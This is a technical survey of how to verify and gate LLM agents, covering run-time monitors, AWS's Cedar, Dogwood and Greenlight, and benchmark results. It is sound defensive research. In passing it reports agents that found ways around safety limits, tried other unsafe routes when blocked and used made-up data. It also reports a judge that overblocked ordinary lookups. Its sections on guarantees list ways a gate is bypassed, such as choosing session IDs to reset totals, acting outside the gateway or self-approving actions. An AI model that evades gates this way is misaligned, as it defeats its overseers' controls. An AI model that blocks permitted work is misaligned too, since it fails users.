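A tiny change to every pixel leaves an image looking the same, so verifiers can reasonably require the label to stay the same. Text has no equivalent, because the smallest change replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Verifiers therefore work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether GPT-2's most probable next token stays the same when every number in the embeddings changes slightly. They certified that this token stays ahead of the other 19 leading candidates in 45 of 50 cases, and ahead of the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in 20. These certificates are weaker than proofs because they depend on an error estimate from sampling, which the researchers doubled as a safety margin.

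The permitted change was only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. No other text of the same length is that close, so each certificate covers one real text and infinitely many points that do not correspond to any text.

A larger set can include other real texts. For the VNN-COMP sentence classifier, the set is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several paraphrases. But the box may leave out paraphrases that nobody generated, or include sentences that mean something else. The proof also doesn't cover the separate language model that produces the embeddings.

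Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a set from the synonyms of each word. Current verifiers cannot propagate such a set through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff checked individual layers. Even if a verifier could handle the full model, it might not be true that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the next token unchanged. In 21% of their tests on GPT-2, one such replacement changed it.

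For an agent, distance is often the wrong measure. "Pay the printing company" and "Don't pay the printing company" differ by one word but call for opposite actions. A French translation of the first calls for the same action, even though it shares no words with the original. To verify P3, which forbids emails after the user revokes access, X would have to contain every conversation in which the user has revoked access, in any wording and with any other messages before or after, and the inputs within a small distance of an example don't include all of those conversations.

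The output is also difficult to verify. A tool call consists of many tokens, and the model takes each one as input before it produces the next, so even a single action is a closed loop.

### Querying the model in every state

A different approach records what the network does in every state it can reach, without examining the network's internals. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* for simple tasks in which the model sees only the current state. They call such a policy memoryless.

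Their tool starts with a Markov decision process, a formal model that lists the states, the possible actions in each, and the probability of each result. It then builds a smaller model:

1. Describe the starting state in a prompt and query the language model.
2. Extract an action from the answer.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to.
4. Repeat for each new state until there are none left.

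Each reachable state now has exactly one action, so the result is a Markov chain, which contains only states and the probabilities of moving between them. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability of failure.

Suppose the payment assistant makes a transfer, which succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise times out. After a timeout, the language model chooses to retry. In half of these cases the first payment had in fact gone through, so the supplier gets paid twice. In the other half, the assistant is back where it started. The probability p of a double payment satisfies:

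p = 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5p)

This gives p ≈ 5.3%. If the model checked the bank's records after a timeout, and the records were always right, p would be zero.

Gross and colleagues tested five language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three small tasks and compared them with a policy trained by trial and error.

| Task | Failure | Probability of failure, language models | Trained policy | States reached by language models |
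|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | run out of fuel | 0% for two models, 100% for three | 0% | 6 to 11 |
| Frozen Lake | fall into the water | 0% for one model, 96% to 98% for four | 18% | 4 to 17 |
| Stock market | lose everything | 0% for three models, 15% for one | 0% | 48 to 691 |

The fifth model did not finish the stock market task within five hours. It was the smallest of the five, but it writes out its reasoning before each answer, and it took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

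Mistral, the model that never fell into the water on Frozen Lake, reached only four states. Any path from the start to the goal passes through at least seven squares, so Mistral's policy was safe but never reached the goal. The figures are consistent with a policy that always tries to move up from the top row of the grid.

Because this method only queries the model, it can handle a network of any size. The time it needs depends on the number of states and how long each answer takes. The result covers only the exact prompts used, so changing their wording would require new queries. The researchers fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer, but the answers may vary on a busy server.

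The lack of memory is a bigger limitation. Agents normally see the conversation history, so each history is a separate state, and there are soon too many states to query. A developer could instead show the model only a short summary, such as the assistant's position in its program and whether access is on. The small payment program had eight such states, so eight queries would cover them all, but an assistant that sees only this summary cannot read an invoice.

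### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Running a network on every possible input would prove how accurate it is, but this usually takes far too long. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explores whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which internal computations produce a model's output, can shorten the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. More faithful explanations give tighter guarantees with less computation.

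The researchers proved such guarantees for transformers with a single attention layer that pick the largest of K numbers. If K is 4 and there are 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million inputs. If the network works by directing most of its attention to the largest number and copying it, a proof can check that attention favours the larger number by a wide enough margin in each of only 4,096 ordered pairs.

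The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation left out. A proof has to allow for the possibility that all the unexplained pieces push the output in the wrong direction at once. If 100 pieces each have an error of up to 0.01, the worst-case total is 1, although random errors would mostly cancel and typically total less than 0.1. The researchers suggest using estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case bounds, but the result would no longer be a proof.

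Newer work on larger models makes narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The proof covers 1,280 prompts, few enough to run one by one, so its main contribution is a checked explanation of how the circuit works. The researchers also had to alter the model after training by removing its normalisation steps and replacing some of its attention heads (the parts that select which tokens to draw on) with short programs.

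Zhang and colleagues examined two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier research had identified as detectors of repeated words. They proved that a very small change to the embeddings leaves one head's main target unchanged in all 60 test prompts. For the other head, they could prove this in only one prompt. Ordinary inspection of single inputs had not revealed this difference.

Explanations of larger models often come from a second, simpler network that imitates part of the model and whose neurons have readable labels. Ladner and Althoff retrained one of these networks for GPT-2 and reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90%, but they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active labels that they would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. A proof that the payment assistant obeys P3 could not rely on labels that might change with the wording, so developers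 who need a guarantee usually leave the network unverified and restrict its actions instead.

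## Blocking forbidden actions at run time

A gate checks each proposed action before it takes effect, so it can give the same guarantee for any language model. But it can enforce only certain kinds of rules, and only if the agent cannot bypass it.

### What a gate does

When the agent proposes a tool call, the surrounding program passes the call to the gate instead of running it. The gate works out what its record of earlier actions would become if the call went ahead, and checks whether that new record complies with the rule. If it does, the gate saves the new record and releases the call. Otherwise, the gate keeps the old record and either blocks the call or replaces it with another.

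To enforce P2, the cap on daily transfers to each recipient, the gate keeps one total for each recipient and day. With a cap of $500, a morning's work might go like this:

| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 to the printing company | $0 | $300 | allow |
| $250 to the printing company | $300 | $550 | block |
| $250 to a paper supplier | $0 | $250 | allow |
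| $200 to the printing company | $300 | $500 | allow |
| $1 to the printing company | $500 | $501 | block |

The next day, the gate starts new totals under the new date, so it never has to reset the old ones. The gate must also reject negative amounts. A bank would probably refuse a transfer of −$400, but if the gate had already added that amount to its total, the total would drop by $400 and the gate would allow an extra $400 in transfers.

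A gate that replaces actions could have reduced the second transfer from $250 to $200. P2 would still hold, but the printing company's invoice would be only partly paid, which may be worse than paying it late. Replacement works better when the action has a harmless version, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses refunds to show what such a gate achieves. Suppose the gate limits each refund to the original price and allows one refund per order. With 1,000 orders at $40 each, total refunds cannot exceed $40,000, whatever text an attacker gets the agent to read.

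### Why gates enforce only safety properties

A gate has a record of the past and one proposed action, but no information about what the agent will propose later. Ray credits Schneider with the classic 2000 result that monitors of running programs can enforce only safety properties. For such a monitor, blocking an action is justified only if the action would make a violation certain, and a trace can violate a liveness property without containing any such action.

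To enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", the gate must allow or block each payment before anyone can know whether the assistant will confirm it. Suppose the assistant proposes to pay the printing company. If the gate allows the payment, the assistant may never propose the confirmation, and the gate cannot take the money back. If the gate blocks the payment, it may be stopping an assistant that was about to send the confirmation.

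A more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), can hold actions back. It would keep the payment in a queue until the assistant proposed the confirmation, then release both. This works only for actions that can wait. If the assistant needs the bank's reference number to write the confirmation, it will wait for the payment while the monitor waits for the confirmation.

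Developers can often enforce a related safety property instead. For example, a gate can block any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This ensures that at most one payment is unconfirmed at any time, although that payment may never be confirmed.

A gate cannot enforce a deadline by blocking an action. "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is a safety property, but it is violated when time runs out, and the gate cannot stop time from passing. Ray cites 2013 work by Basin and colleagues that separates events a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe.

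### Which rules have an effective gate

Ray's theorem states exactly which rules a gate can enforce without interfering with an agent that follows them. A gate is sound if the trace it lets through always satisfies the rule, and transparent if it changes nothing whenever the agent's proposals already comply. The theorem calls for an effective gate, which meets both requirements. A gate that blocks everything is sound for P1, P2 and P3, but it isn't transparent because it also blocks compliant actions, while allowing everything is transparent but lets violations through.

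For any rule that at least one trace satisfies, an effective gate exists if and only if:

1. the rule is a safety property, and
2. a program can decide, for every finite history, whether that history is still acceptable.

If both conditions hold, the gate is easy to build. Before each action, the gate runs the program on the history plus the proposed action, and blocks the action if the result is unacceptable. The gate is sound because a trace can break a safety property only through an action the gate would block, and transparent because compliant traces contain no such actions.

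For the other direction, suppose there is an effective gate for a rule that is not a safety property. Some trace then breaks the rule even though every finite initial part of it has an acceptable continuation. Suppose an agent proposes that trace to the gate one action at a time. At each step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, could be the start of an acceptable trace, so transparency requires the gate to allow the proposed action. The gate therefore allows the whole trace, which breaks the rule, so the gate isn't sound after all.

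The second condition follows because the gate itself can serve as the required program. A history is acceptable exactly when the gate would let all of it through.

The proof requires soundness over the whole trace, as defined above. Ray's formal definition counts only violations that appear in a finite history. No finite history can violate "Every payment is eventually confirmed", so under that definition a gate that allowed every action would count as effective for that requirement.

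The second condition excludes some safety properties, such as "never send a customer a program that would run forever". The agent violates this property at a definite step, when it sends such a program, but Turing's result means that no gate can always recognise the violation. A gate that blocked every program it could not prove to terminate would be sound but not transparent.

Ray also proves that a gate that must be right with probability one cannot enforce more rules by replacing actions or making random choices. Replacing actions can only make the gate's interventions less disruptive.

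P2 and P3 meet both conditions. P1, which forbids emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, meets them only if the gate gets correct information about whether each email contains personal data.

### When the gate needs a judge

In practice, a judge supplies that information by giving each action a risk score. The gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions.

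Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that this trade-off has a limit. For a given source of information and a given share of missed violations, the gate must block at least a certain share of harmless actions. No combination of judges or extra processing can lower that minimum using the same information.

Telling a judge where an instruction came from can help it recognise unauthorised actions. In one of Ray's tests, each of 123 pairs contained the same action twice, once on the user's instruction and once on an instruction from a tool's output, which had no authority. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A judge that received only the action could not have told the two apart. The source made little difference to a model with 3 billion parameters, which gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs.

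A developer can also use a method called conformal risk control, which chooses the threshold from a collection of known violations so that the overall risk stays below a target. Suppose a run has 20 steps and the developer accepts a 5% chance that the gate lets any violation through. Dividing the risk equally allows a 0.25% chance of a miss at each step. The developer then needs at least 399 examples of violations, because with fewer the method can meet the target only by blocking every action.

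This guarantee holds only on average over many runs and many possible sets of examples. It also depends on future violations resembling the examples, which they may not if an attacker chooses them.

Ray tried the method on 23 judges, using 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. With a target of 5% missed violations for a single action, every judge had to block everything because the sample, half of the 35 violations, was too small. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

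Results were better on a hand-made set of 60 actions, where a 7-billion-parameter judge with the same 10% target missed about 6% of violations and blocked only 3% of harmless actions. The AgentDojo items were instructions without the surrounding conversation, which probably made them harder to judge.

### Checking the rules before using them

Before using a rule, a company may want to check whether the rule can ever block anything. Ray shows that this can be impossible to determine even when the rule is easy to enforce.

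When rules can use two counters that go up, go down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every rule whether it could ever block an action. A short list of instructions with two such counters can simulate any computer program. For any program Q, we can therefore write a rule whose counters follow Q one step at a time as the agent acts, and which forbids the action at which Q would finish. The rule can block an action if and only if Q finishes, and no algorithm can decide for every Q whether it finishes. A gate could still enforce the rule easily, because it would only have to update two numbers at each action.

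The question becomes decidable, and in PSPACE, for a simpler class of rules. The main restrictions are that counters only increase, a rule compares each counter only with fixed numbers, and each recipient has a separate record. Two simplifications then make the analysis possible without missing any violations.

The exact total doesn't matter once it passes the cap, so for a cap of $500 in whole dollars, the analysis needs only 502 values, one for each total from $0 to $500 and one for "over $500". As in model checking, the analysis can also examine a single recipient, because an agent that can break the rule at all can break it with just one.

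This class includes P2, P3, daily call limits, and rules that require an identity check before access to data. Even within this class, analysing a large set of rules may take a long time.

A small extension can take a rule outside the class. For example, "Never pay out more than has come in" compares two totals that only increase, but the difference between them can rise or fall. With enough comparisons of this kind, the rules can again simulate any program.

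### Cedar and rules about one call

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, uses the Cedar language for access rules. According to AWS, the service's gateway sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every call unless a Cedar rule permits it and the rule's conditions are met.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Cedar evaluates one request at a time and always gives the same answer to the same request. A Cedar rule can therefore block a single $600 transfer but will allow two $300 transfers.

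This restriction makes the rules easier to analyse. Cedar's tools translate them into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. To check a change to the rules, the solver searches for a request that the new rules would allow and the old ones would deny. If the solver proves that there is none, the change grants no new permissions. According to AWS, the tools can also check, for example, whether two sets of rules are equivalent and whether a new rule would accidentally deny all access.

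These answers are about the rules, and the software that applies them could still contain errors. AWS used Lean to verify Cedar's specification, then used tests rather than a proof to check that the Rust code that makes the decisions matches it.

Developers typically report that each check takes less than a millisecond, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*. Those figures are for applications in general, but for an agent the delay would be small compared with the time a language model takes to produce a call.

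### Dogwood and rules about sequences

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. A rule can check whether an event happened within a period, how many times it happened, or what its amounts total. Before each decision, a program computes the answers from a log of events and passes them to Cedar as extra data.

AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for these rules in AgentCore, gives the example of an agent that sells shares. The rule permits a sale if the agent received an approval for the same stock and number of shares within the previous hour. But a sale does not use up the approval, so an agent with one approval to sell 100 shares could sell 100 shares several times within the hour after receiving it, unless another rule limited the number of sales.

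Overlapping calls can cause a less obvious error, which AWS illustrated when it released the language. Suppose total transfers are capped at $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at almost the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so the gate allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. If the rule adds up requested transfers instead, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the gate denies it. However, a transfer that the bank later rejects still counts toward the cap under this rule.

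Automated analysis could help find mistakes like these. But InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, and that AWS created a separate language for this reason. *Temporal policies* explains how to write, enforce and monitor the rules but does not mention analysing them. Another AWS example creates a temporal rule with a setting that rejects the rule if validation finds a problem. Some checks therefore apply, but they may only catch errors such as misspelled field names.

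Ray's decidable class includes several rules about sequences, so this kind of analysis is possible for those rules. But the class allows only totals that never fall. Dogwood can add up amounts over a moving period, such as the last hour, and those totals fall as old events drop out. Rules outside the class may still be analysable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

AgentCore also lets a condition look back at most 24 hours. This is enough for P2, because a day's earlier transfers all fall within that period, but it isn't enough for P3. A rule that blocks emails if the user revoked access within the last 24 hours would allow them again a day later. To make the ban permanent, a developer would have to withdraw the permission to send email.

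Dogwood can take longer to make a decision as the event log grows. AWS lets customers measure this delay for their own agents, but *Temporal policies* gives no typical figure.

### What AWS Greenlight analyses

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against a company's rules. A language model drafts the rules from company documents and records of earlier tool calls, and people approve them. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* reports that the service then deploys the rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, a sealed environment for running agents. AWS describes Strands Box as "powered by Dogwood", so Greenlight's rules can run on software designed for rules about sequences.

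ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes Matt Garman, the head of AWS, as saying of the service that mathematical logic proves an agent cannot break a specified rule. Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, made a narrower claim in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said Greenlight goes through combinations of possible tool calls and returns a counterexample if one of them breaks a rule. If it finds none, Bice calls the result a proof, but one that applies only to the rules and the system that the company has specified and modelled.

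UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, which relays a Fortune report, also limits the claim to all combinations of actions within a specified model. So by AWS's account, Greenlight does analyse combinations of calls.

The value of the proof depends on what the model contains, which none of these reports describes. A model without amounts could not be used to check P2, and one in which each call finishes before the next begins would miss the three overlapping transfers. The reports also do not explain how Greenlight's analysis is consistent with the reported lack of analysis for Dogwood's temporal conditions. AWS may have developed a new method, or Greenlight may analyse only some of the rules it deploys.

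According to Help Net Security, Greenlight flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. It can also show which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. This helps test whether the rule is too strict, but only against calls that agents have already made.

| System | What AWS proves | What AWS or the customer tests | What the customer must trust |
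|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | the language's specification, and answers about every possible single call | the running code, against the specification | the data that comes with each call |
| Dogwood | no Cedar-style analysis of temporal conditions, according to InfoQ | decisions in a trial mode that logs them without enforcing them | the event log, its timestamps and the session IDs |
| Greenlight | no combination of calls in the model breaks a rule | the effect of a new rule on recorded calls | the model and the choice of rules |

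### Gates in research systems

Other gates check calls and respond to them differently. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents AgentSpec, in which each rule has three parts: an event that triggers it, a condition to test, and a response. For the payment assistant, the event could be a transfer, the condition an amount over $200, and the response a request for the user's confirmation.

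The response determines how strong the guarantee is. If AgentSpec waits for the user's confirmation, no transfer over $200 can go ahead without it. If it instead has a language model reconsider the action, this may prevent many mistakes, but the model can still go ahead with the transfer, so the rule guarantees nothing about it.

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, translates its rules into logic and uses an SMT solver to check each call against the trace so far. It can also replace a forbidden call with a compliant one by restricting what the language model can write. Ray points out that this works only if a safe substitute exists. For instance, after the user has revoked access, no version of "send the email" complies with P3, so the agent has to do something else or stop.

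In some systems, a language model writes the checking program. An error in that program can let violations through, no matter how strictly the gate applies it. VeriGuard, by Miculicich and colleagues (2025), addresses this by verifying the generated code against a specification. The proof then depends on that specification, which can have the same errors as any other translation from written instructions.

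### What the guarantee depends on

For any of these gates, the guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate, the gate's record is accurate, and the agent cannot change the record or the rules.

The first condition is that the agent can reach other systems only through the gateway. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that temporal rules can cover tool calls, messages to other agents and requests to language models, provided they go through the gateway. An agent with a terminal and the bank's password could make a transfer directly, and the gateway would have no record of it. Developers can prevent this by keeping passwords out of the agent's environment and blocking its other network connections. Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default.

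One permitted call can contain many actions. If a tool runs code that the agent has written, the gate may receive a single request to run a program that makes ten transfers. Either those transfers must pass through the gate too, or the program must run where it cannot make them. A tool that sets up a weekly payment raises a similar problem, because the payments continue after the gate has allowed the call.

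*Temporal policies* states that the rules do not control requests between a gateway and an agent's running environment if the two are in different AWS accounts or regions. If a request passes through a company's own server on the way, that server must forward a token that links the agent's actions.

The record can be inaccurate even if the sum is correct. InfoQ lists what anyone running Dogwood independently has to provide, including trusted timestamps, proof of where each event came from, durable storage, and separation between different customers' histories. For P3, the gate also has to be notified when the user revokes access. If the user revokes it on a settings page that sends nothing to the gate, emails will continue to go out.

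AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's ID. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls resets with each new session. Running totals reset too. If the payment assistant can choose the ID, it can send the printing company $500 in each of three sessions on the same day, for a total of $1,500. Adding or changing a temporal rule also ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history, so an administrator who changes a rule at noon clears the morning's totals.

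To enforce P2 across sessions, the gate needs a record that outlasts them, such as a total kept in the payment system. Brooker's limit of one refund per order needs a record that lasts even longer, because a customer may ask for a second refund months after the first.

The last condition is partly a matter of ordinary computer security. HKU SPACE AI Hub explains that agents in AgentCore never see the rules' logic or directly access the stored history. But an agent adds to that history with every call it makes, so what the history proves depends on the tools. In the share-selling example, the gate checks for a recorded approval, which shows a person's decision if the approval tool requires one. If the tool accepts whatever the agent submits, the agent can approve its own sale, and the gate will allow it because the rule is satisfied.

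## Why safe steps do not add up to a safe, finished task

Suppose the user asks the payment assistant to get a better price from the printing company. The assistant opens a confidential quote from a rival printer, writes a short summary, and emails it to the printing company, which is on the approved list. The quote contains no personal data, no money moves, and the user has not revoked access, so P1, P2 and P3 all hold even though the printing company now knows its rival's price.

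An agent can pass the permission check on every tool it uses and still produce an unsafe combined effect, which Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call permission laundering in *ChainCaps*. Such problems seem to be common. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites tests of 20 open-source agent applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when an agent used several tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) also notes that a harmful aim may become apparent only over the whole run, because each request looks plausible by itself.

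### What each step would have to preserve

Checks on single steps prove something about a whole run if there is an invariant that meets three conditions:

1. It holds in the starting state.
2. If it holds before a permitted action, it also holds afterwards, whatever the tool returns.
3. Whenever it holds, the property that the user cares about holds too.

The invariant then holds after any number of steps, and so does the property. The running totals for P2 work this way.

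In the quote example, the user wants no confidential text to reach an outsider. This property holds at the start, but a permitted action can break it. Nothing confidential has left when the summary is saved in the assistant's drafts, but the gate then permits the assistant to email that draft to an approved outside recipient. The gate cannot prevent this leak because its record does not show where the draft came from.

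The usual repair is to record more and use a stronger invariant. ChainCaps gives every piece of data a list of places it may go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only to places on all their lists. If the quote may go only to the user, a summary of it may go only to the user too, even if the assistant adds notes that the printing company may read. The invariant is now that no data has a wider list than its sources had, and that no data has gone to a place outside its list. Every permitted step preserves this invariant. The guarantee covers only data movements that the gate can detect, and it assumes the tool descriptions are accurate.

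Kamath and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove that their gate, Agent-C, is sound. Their invariant is that the trace so far complies with the rules, meaning that some continuation would satisfy them all. Agent-C preserves this invariant when it releases a call, because it does so only after a solver has accepted the trace with that call added. If it runs out of attempts, it returns an error message, which also preserves the invariant because it changes nothing in any tool.

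An invariant cannot show that a task gets finished, because an agent that does nothing also preserves it. To finish, the agent has to choose useful actions and avoid dead ends. Suppose a company requires an email confirmation of every payment but allows emails only to approved suppliers. Paying a new supplier breaks no rule at the time, but if nobody approves the supplier afterwards, the agent can never send the confirmation. A gate that looked ahead would require the approval before the payment.

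### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how often agents with a verifier finish tasks safely. They used 50 airline tasks and 115 online-shop tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. They tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs:

- **Tool-Calling:** the model acts directly, with no verifier.
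- **Triad:** the same model plans, acts, and verifies each action before it takes effect. The verifier has only general instructions.
- **Triad-Safety:** the verifier also has the policy's rules.

When the verifier rejects an action, the agent receives the reason and can try again. After three rejections in one turn, the system executes the last proposal anyway. The verifier is therefore fallible, and the system as a whole is not sound.

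Every combination ran each task three times, for 2,970 runs in total. A script then searched the traces for three kinds of violation: changing a record before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, and using made-up data. The safe success rate is the share of runs that reached the correct final state without any violation.

| Model | Tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
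|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier did best with GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, where it blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy, but safe success was still below 1%. Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and task type, and 5.3% in the other.

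Safe success was just as rare or rarer without a verifier, so these figures do not show that blocking made it rare. Overall success also hardly changed with a verifier. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since designs with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

A verifier with a high blocking rate can still leave few safe runs, because a single missed violation makes a run unsafe. If a verifier catches 94% of forbidden actions and its errors are independent, it catches all ten in a run with ten violations only 54% of the time. Almost all of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on the shop tasks involved made-up data, which the verifier's general instructions do not mention, so the verifier may not have been checking for them.

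When blocked, some agents tried other unsafe routes, which Dantas and colleagues give as the reason for the low safe success rate. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents with tools developed ways around safety limits without being prompted. But Sah and colleagues report that in nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and looped or stalled until it ran out of turns. Successful runs that broke the policy were also about as common without a verifier, so most were probably not a reaction to blocking.

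Sometimes the process worked as intended. In one run, a customer wanted a refund for a basic economy ticket supposedly booked ten hours earlier. The agent was about to issue it, but the verifier rejected the refund because the booking record was more than 24 hours old. The agent then explained the policy and transferred the customer to a human, which was the correct outcome.

More attempts would probably not have helped much. Only 28 runs included three rejections in a row, and one of those succeeded. In a separate set of shop runs, raising the turn limit from 15 to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and higher limits did not raise it further.

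Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because no independent study has replicated the figures.

### How a gate changes the agent's behaviour

Developers often test a judge on recorded runs, but blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray proves that runs recorded without a gate cannot show how well a gate will work, even when combined with the judge's scores. The proof uses two imaginary systems, A and B, which each propose two actions. Without a gate, they behave identically: the first action breaks the rule with probability q, and the second is always harmless. The judge gives every action the same score.

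Now suppose a gate must never let a violation through. It has to block every first action, because it cannot tell which ones break the rule. After the block, system A always proposes something harmless, so the gate can allow it. System B proposes another violation with probability p, so the gate has to block its second action too. On average, the gate blocks this many harmless actions per run:

- System A: 1 − q
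- System B: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

If q is 0.2 and p is 0.5, the averages are 0.8 and 1.3. Runs without a gate look the same in both systems, so they cannot reveal this difference. Replaying old calls through a new rule, as AWS Greenlight does, also cannot show what the agent would have done after a block.

The alternative is to rerun the agent with the gate switched on. Ray did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent under attack, with 949 runs per condition.

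| Gate's judge | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | none | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge cut successful attacks by more than 90%, but the agent completed 29% fewer tasks. Ray attributes the safety gain to overblocking. Even blocking 78% of calls at random would cut the success rate of single-call attacks to about 1%, if the agent never retried. The gate with the larger judge reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

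Ray also compared 389 tasks one by one. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can cause new failures, although some may be due to chance differences between runs.

### Gates that raised task success

Other studies found that agents completed more tasks with a gate than without one. Kamath and colleagues also used τ-bench, counting a task as completed only if the agent followed the policy. By this measure, Agent-C raised GPT-5's overall success rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. The rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on shop tasks and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline tasks.

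When GPT-5 proposes a forbidden call, Agent-C prompts it for another until one complies or the attempts run out. Agent-C can change a call while the model is generating it only if the model is open-weight. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, the extra work made the average task take 44% longer than with no gate.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that also checks the later consequences of a call. A language model translates a company's manual into temporal logic and rules about call arguments. The system then models the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses the results. It marks a call as unsafe if the call breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps complete an outstanding duty.

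When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the rule and suggests a specific, permitted call instead. For example, if the agent tries to book a business-class ticket that the manual forbids, MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished while duties remain, up to a limit on the number of calls.

Anand and colleagues measured how often all five runs of a task succeeded. For GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR raised that rate from 62% to 77% on office operations, from 21% to 40% on shop tasks, and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, and its rise from 23% to 26% on shop tasks is within the margin of error.

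Their traces also show that an agent can get stuck when a gate blocks its calls without offering a way forward. DynaGuard, a gate with a language-model judge, blocked 50 calls in a row during a flight booking, including simple lookups. Its stated reason was that the agent needed the customer's confirmation, which the manual requires only for some actions. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight.

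Nguyen's *VerAct* reports similar results for a system in which a language model proposes actions and a separate symbolic program checks them. Over 28,080 runs with four language models, the system violated no constraints but succeeded 80.1% of the time. Having language models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, mainly because they confused the timing of events or made arithmetic errors.

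Some designs include a way to continue after a step is blocked. *SEVerA* describes a system that rejects a model's outputs until one meets a formal requirement. If none does, the system uses a fallback it has already verified. It violated no constraints and outperformed unconstrained agents on tests that included a newer version of τ-bench. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* presents a verifier for robots' plans that explains why a plan is unsafe so that the language model can repair it.

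A gate can also help an agent stop. *VReAct* (2026) reports a small pilot in which agents without verification answered none of ten questions, because every run hit a step or token limit. A version with verification answered eight and declined two.

### Why the results differ

Kamath and colleagues tested several gates with the same model on the 115 shop tasks that Sah and colleagues used. Their results for Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, help distinguish between the possible explanations.

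| Gate | What checks the call | What follows a block | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing | 11.3% |
| DynaGuard | language-model judge | error message | 7.2% |
| AgentSpec | fixed rules | error message | 29.4% |
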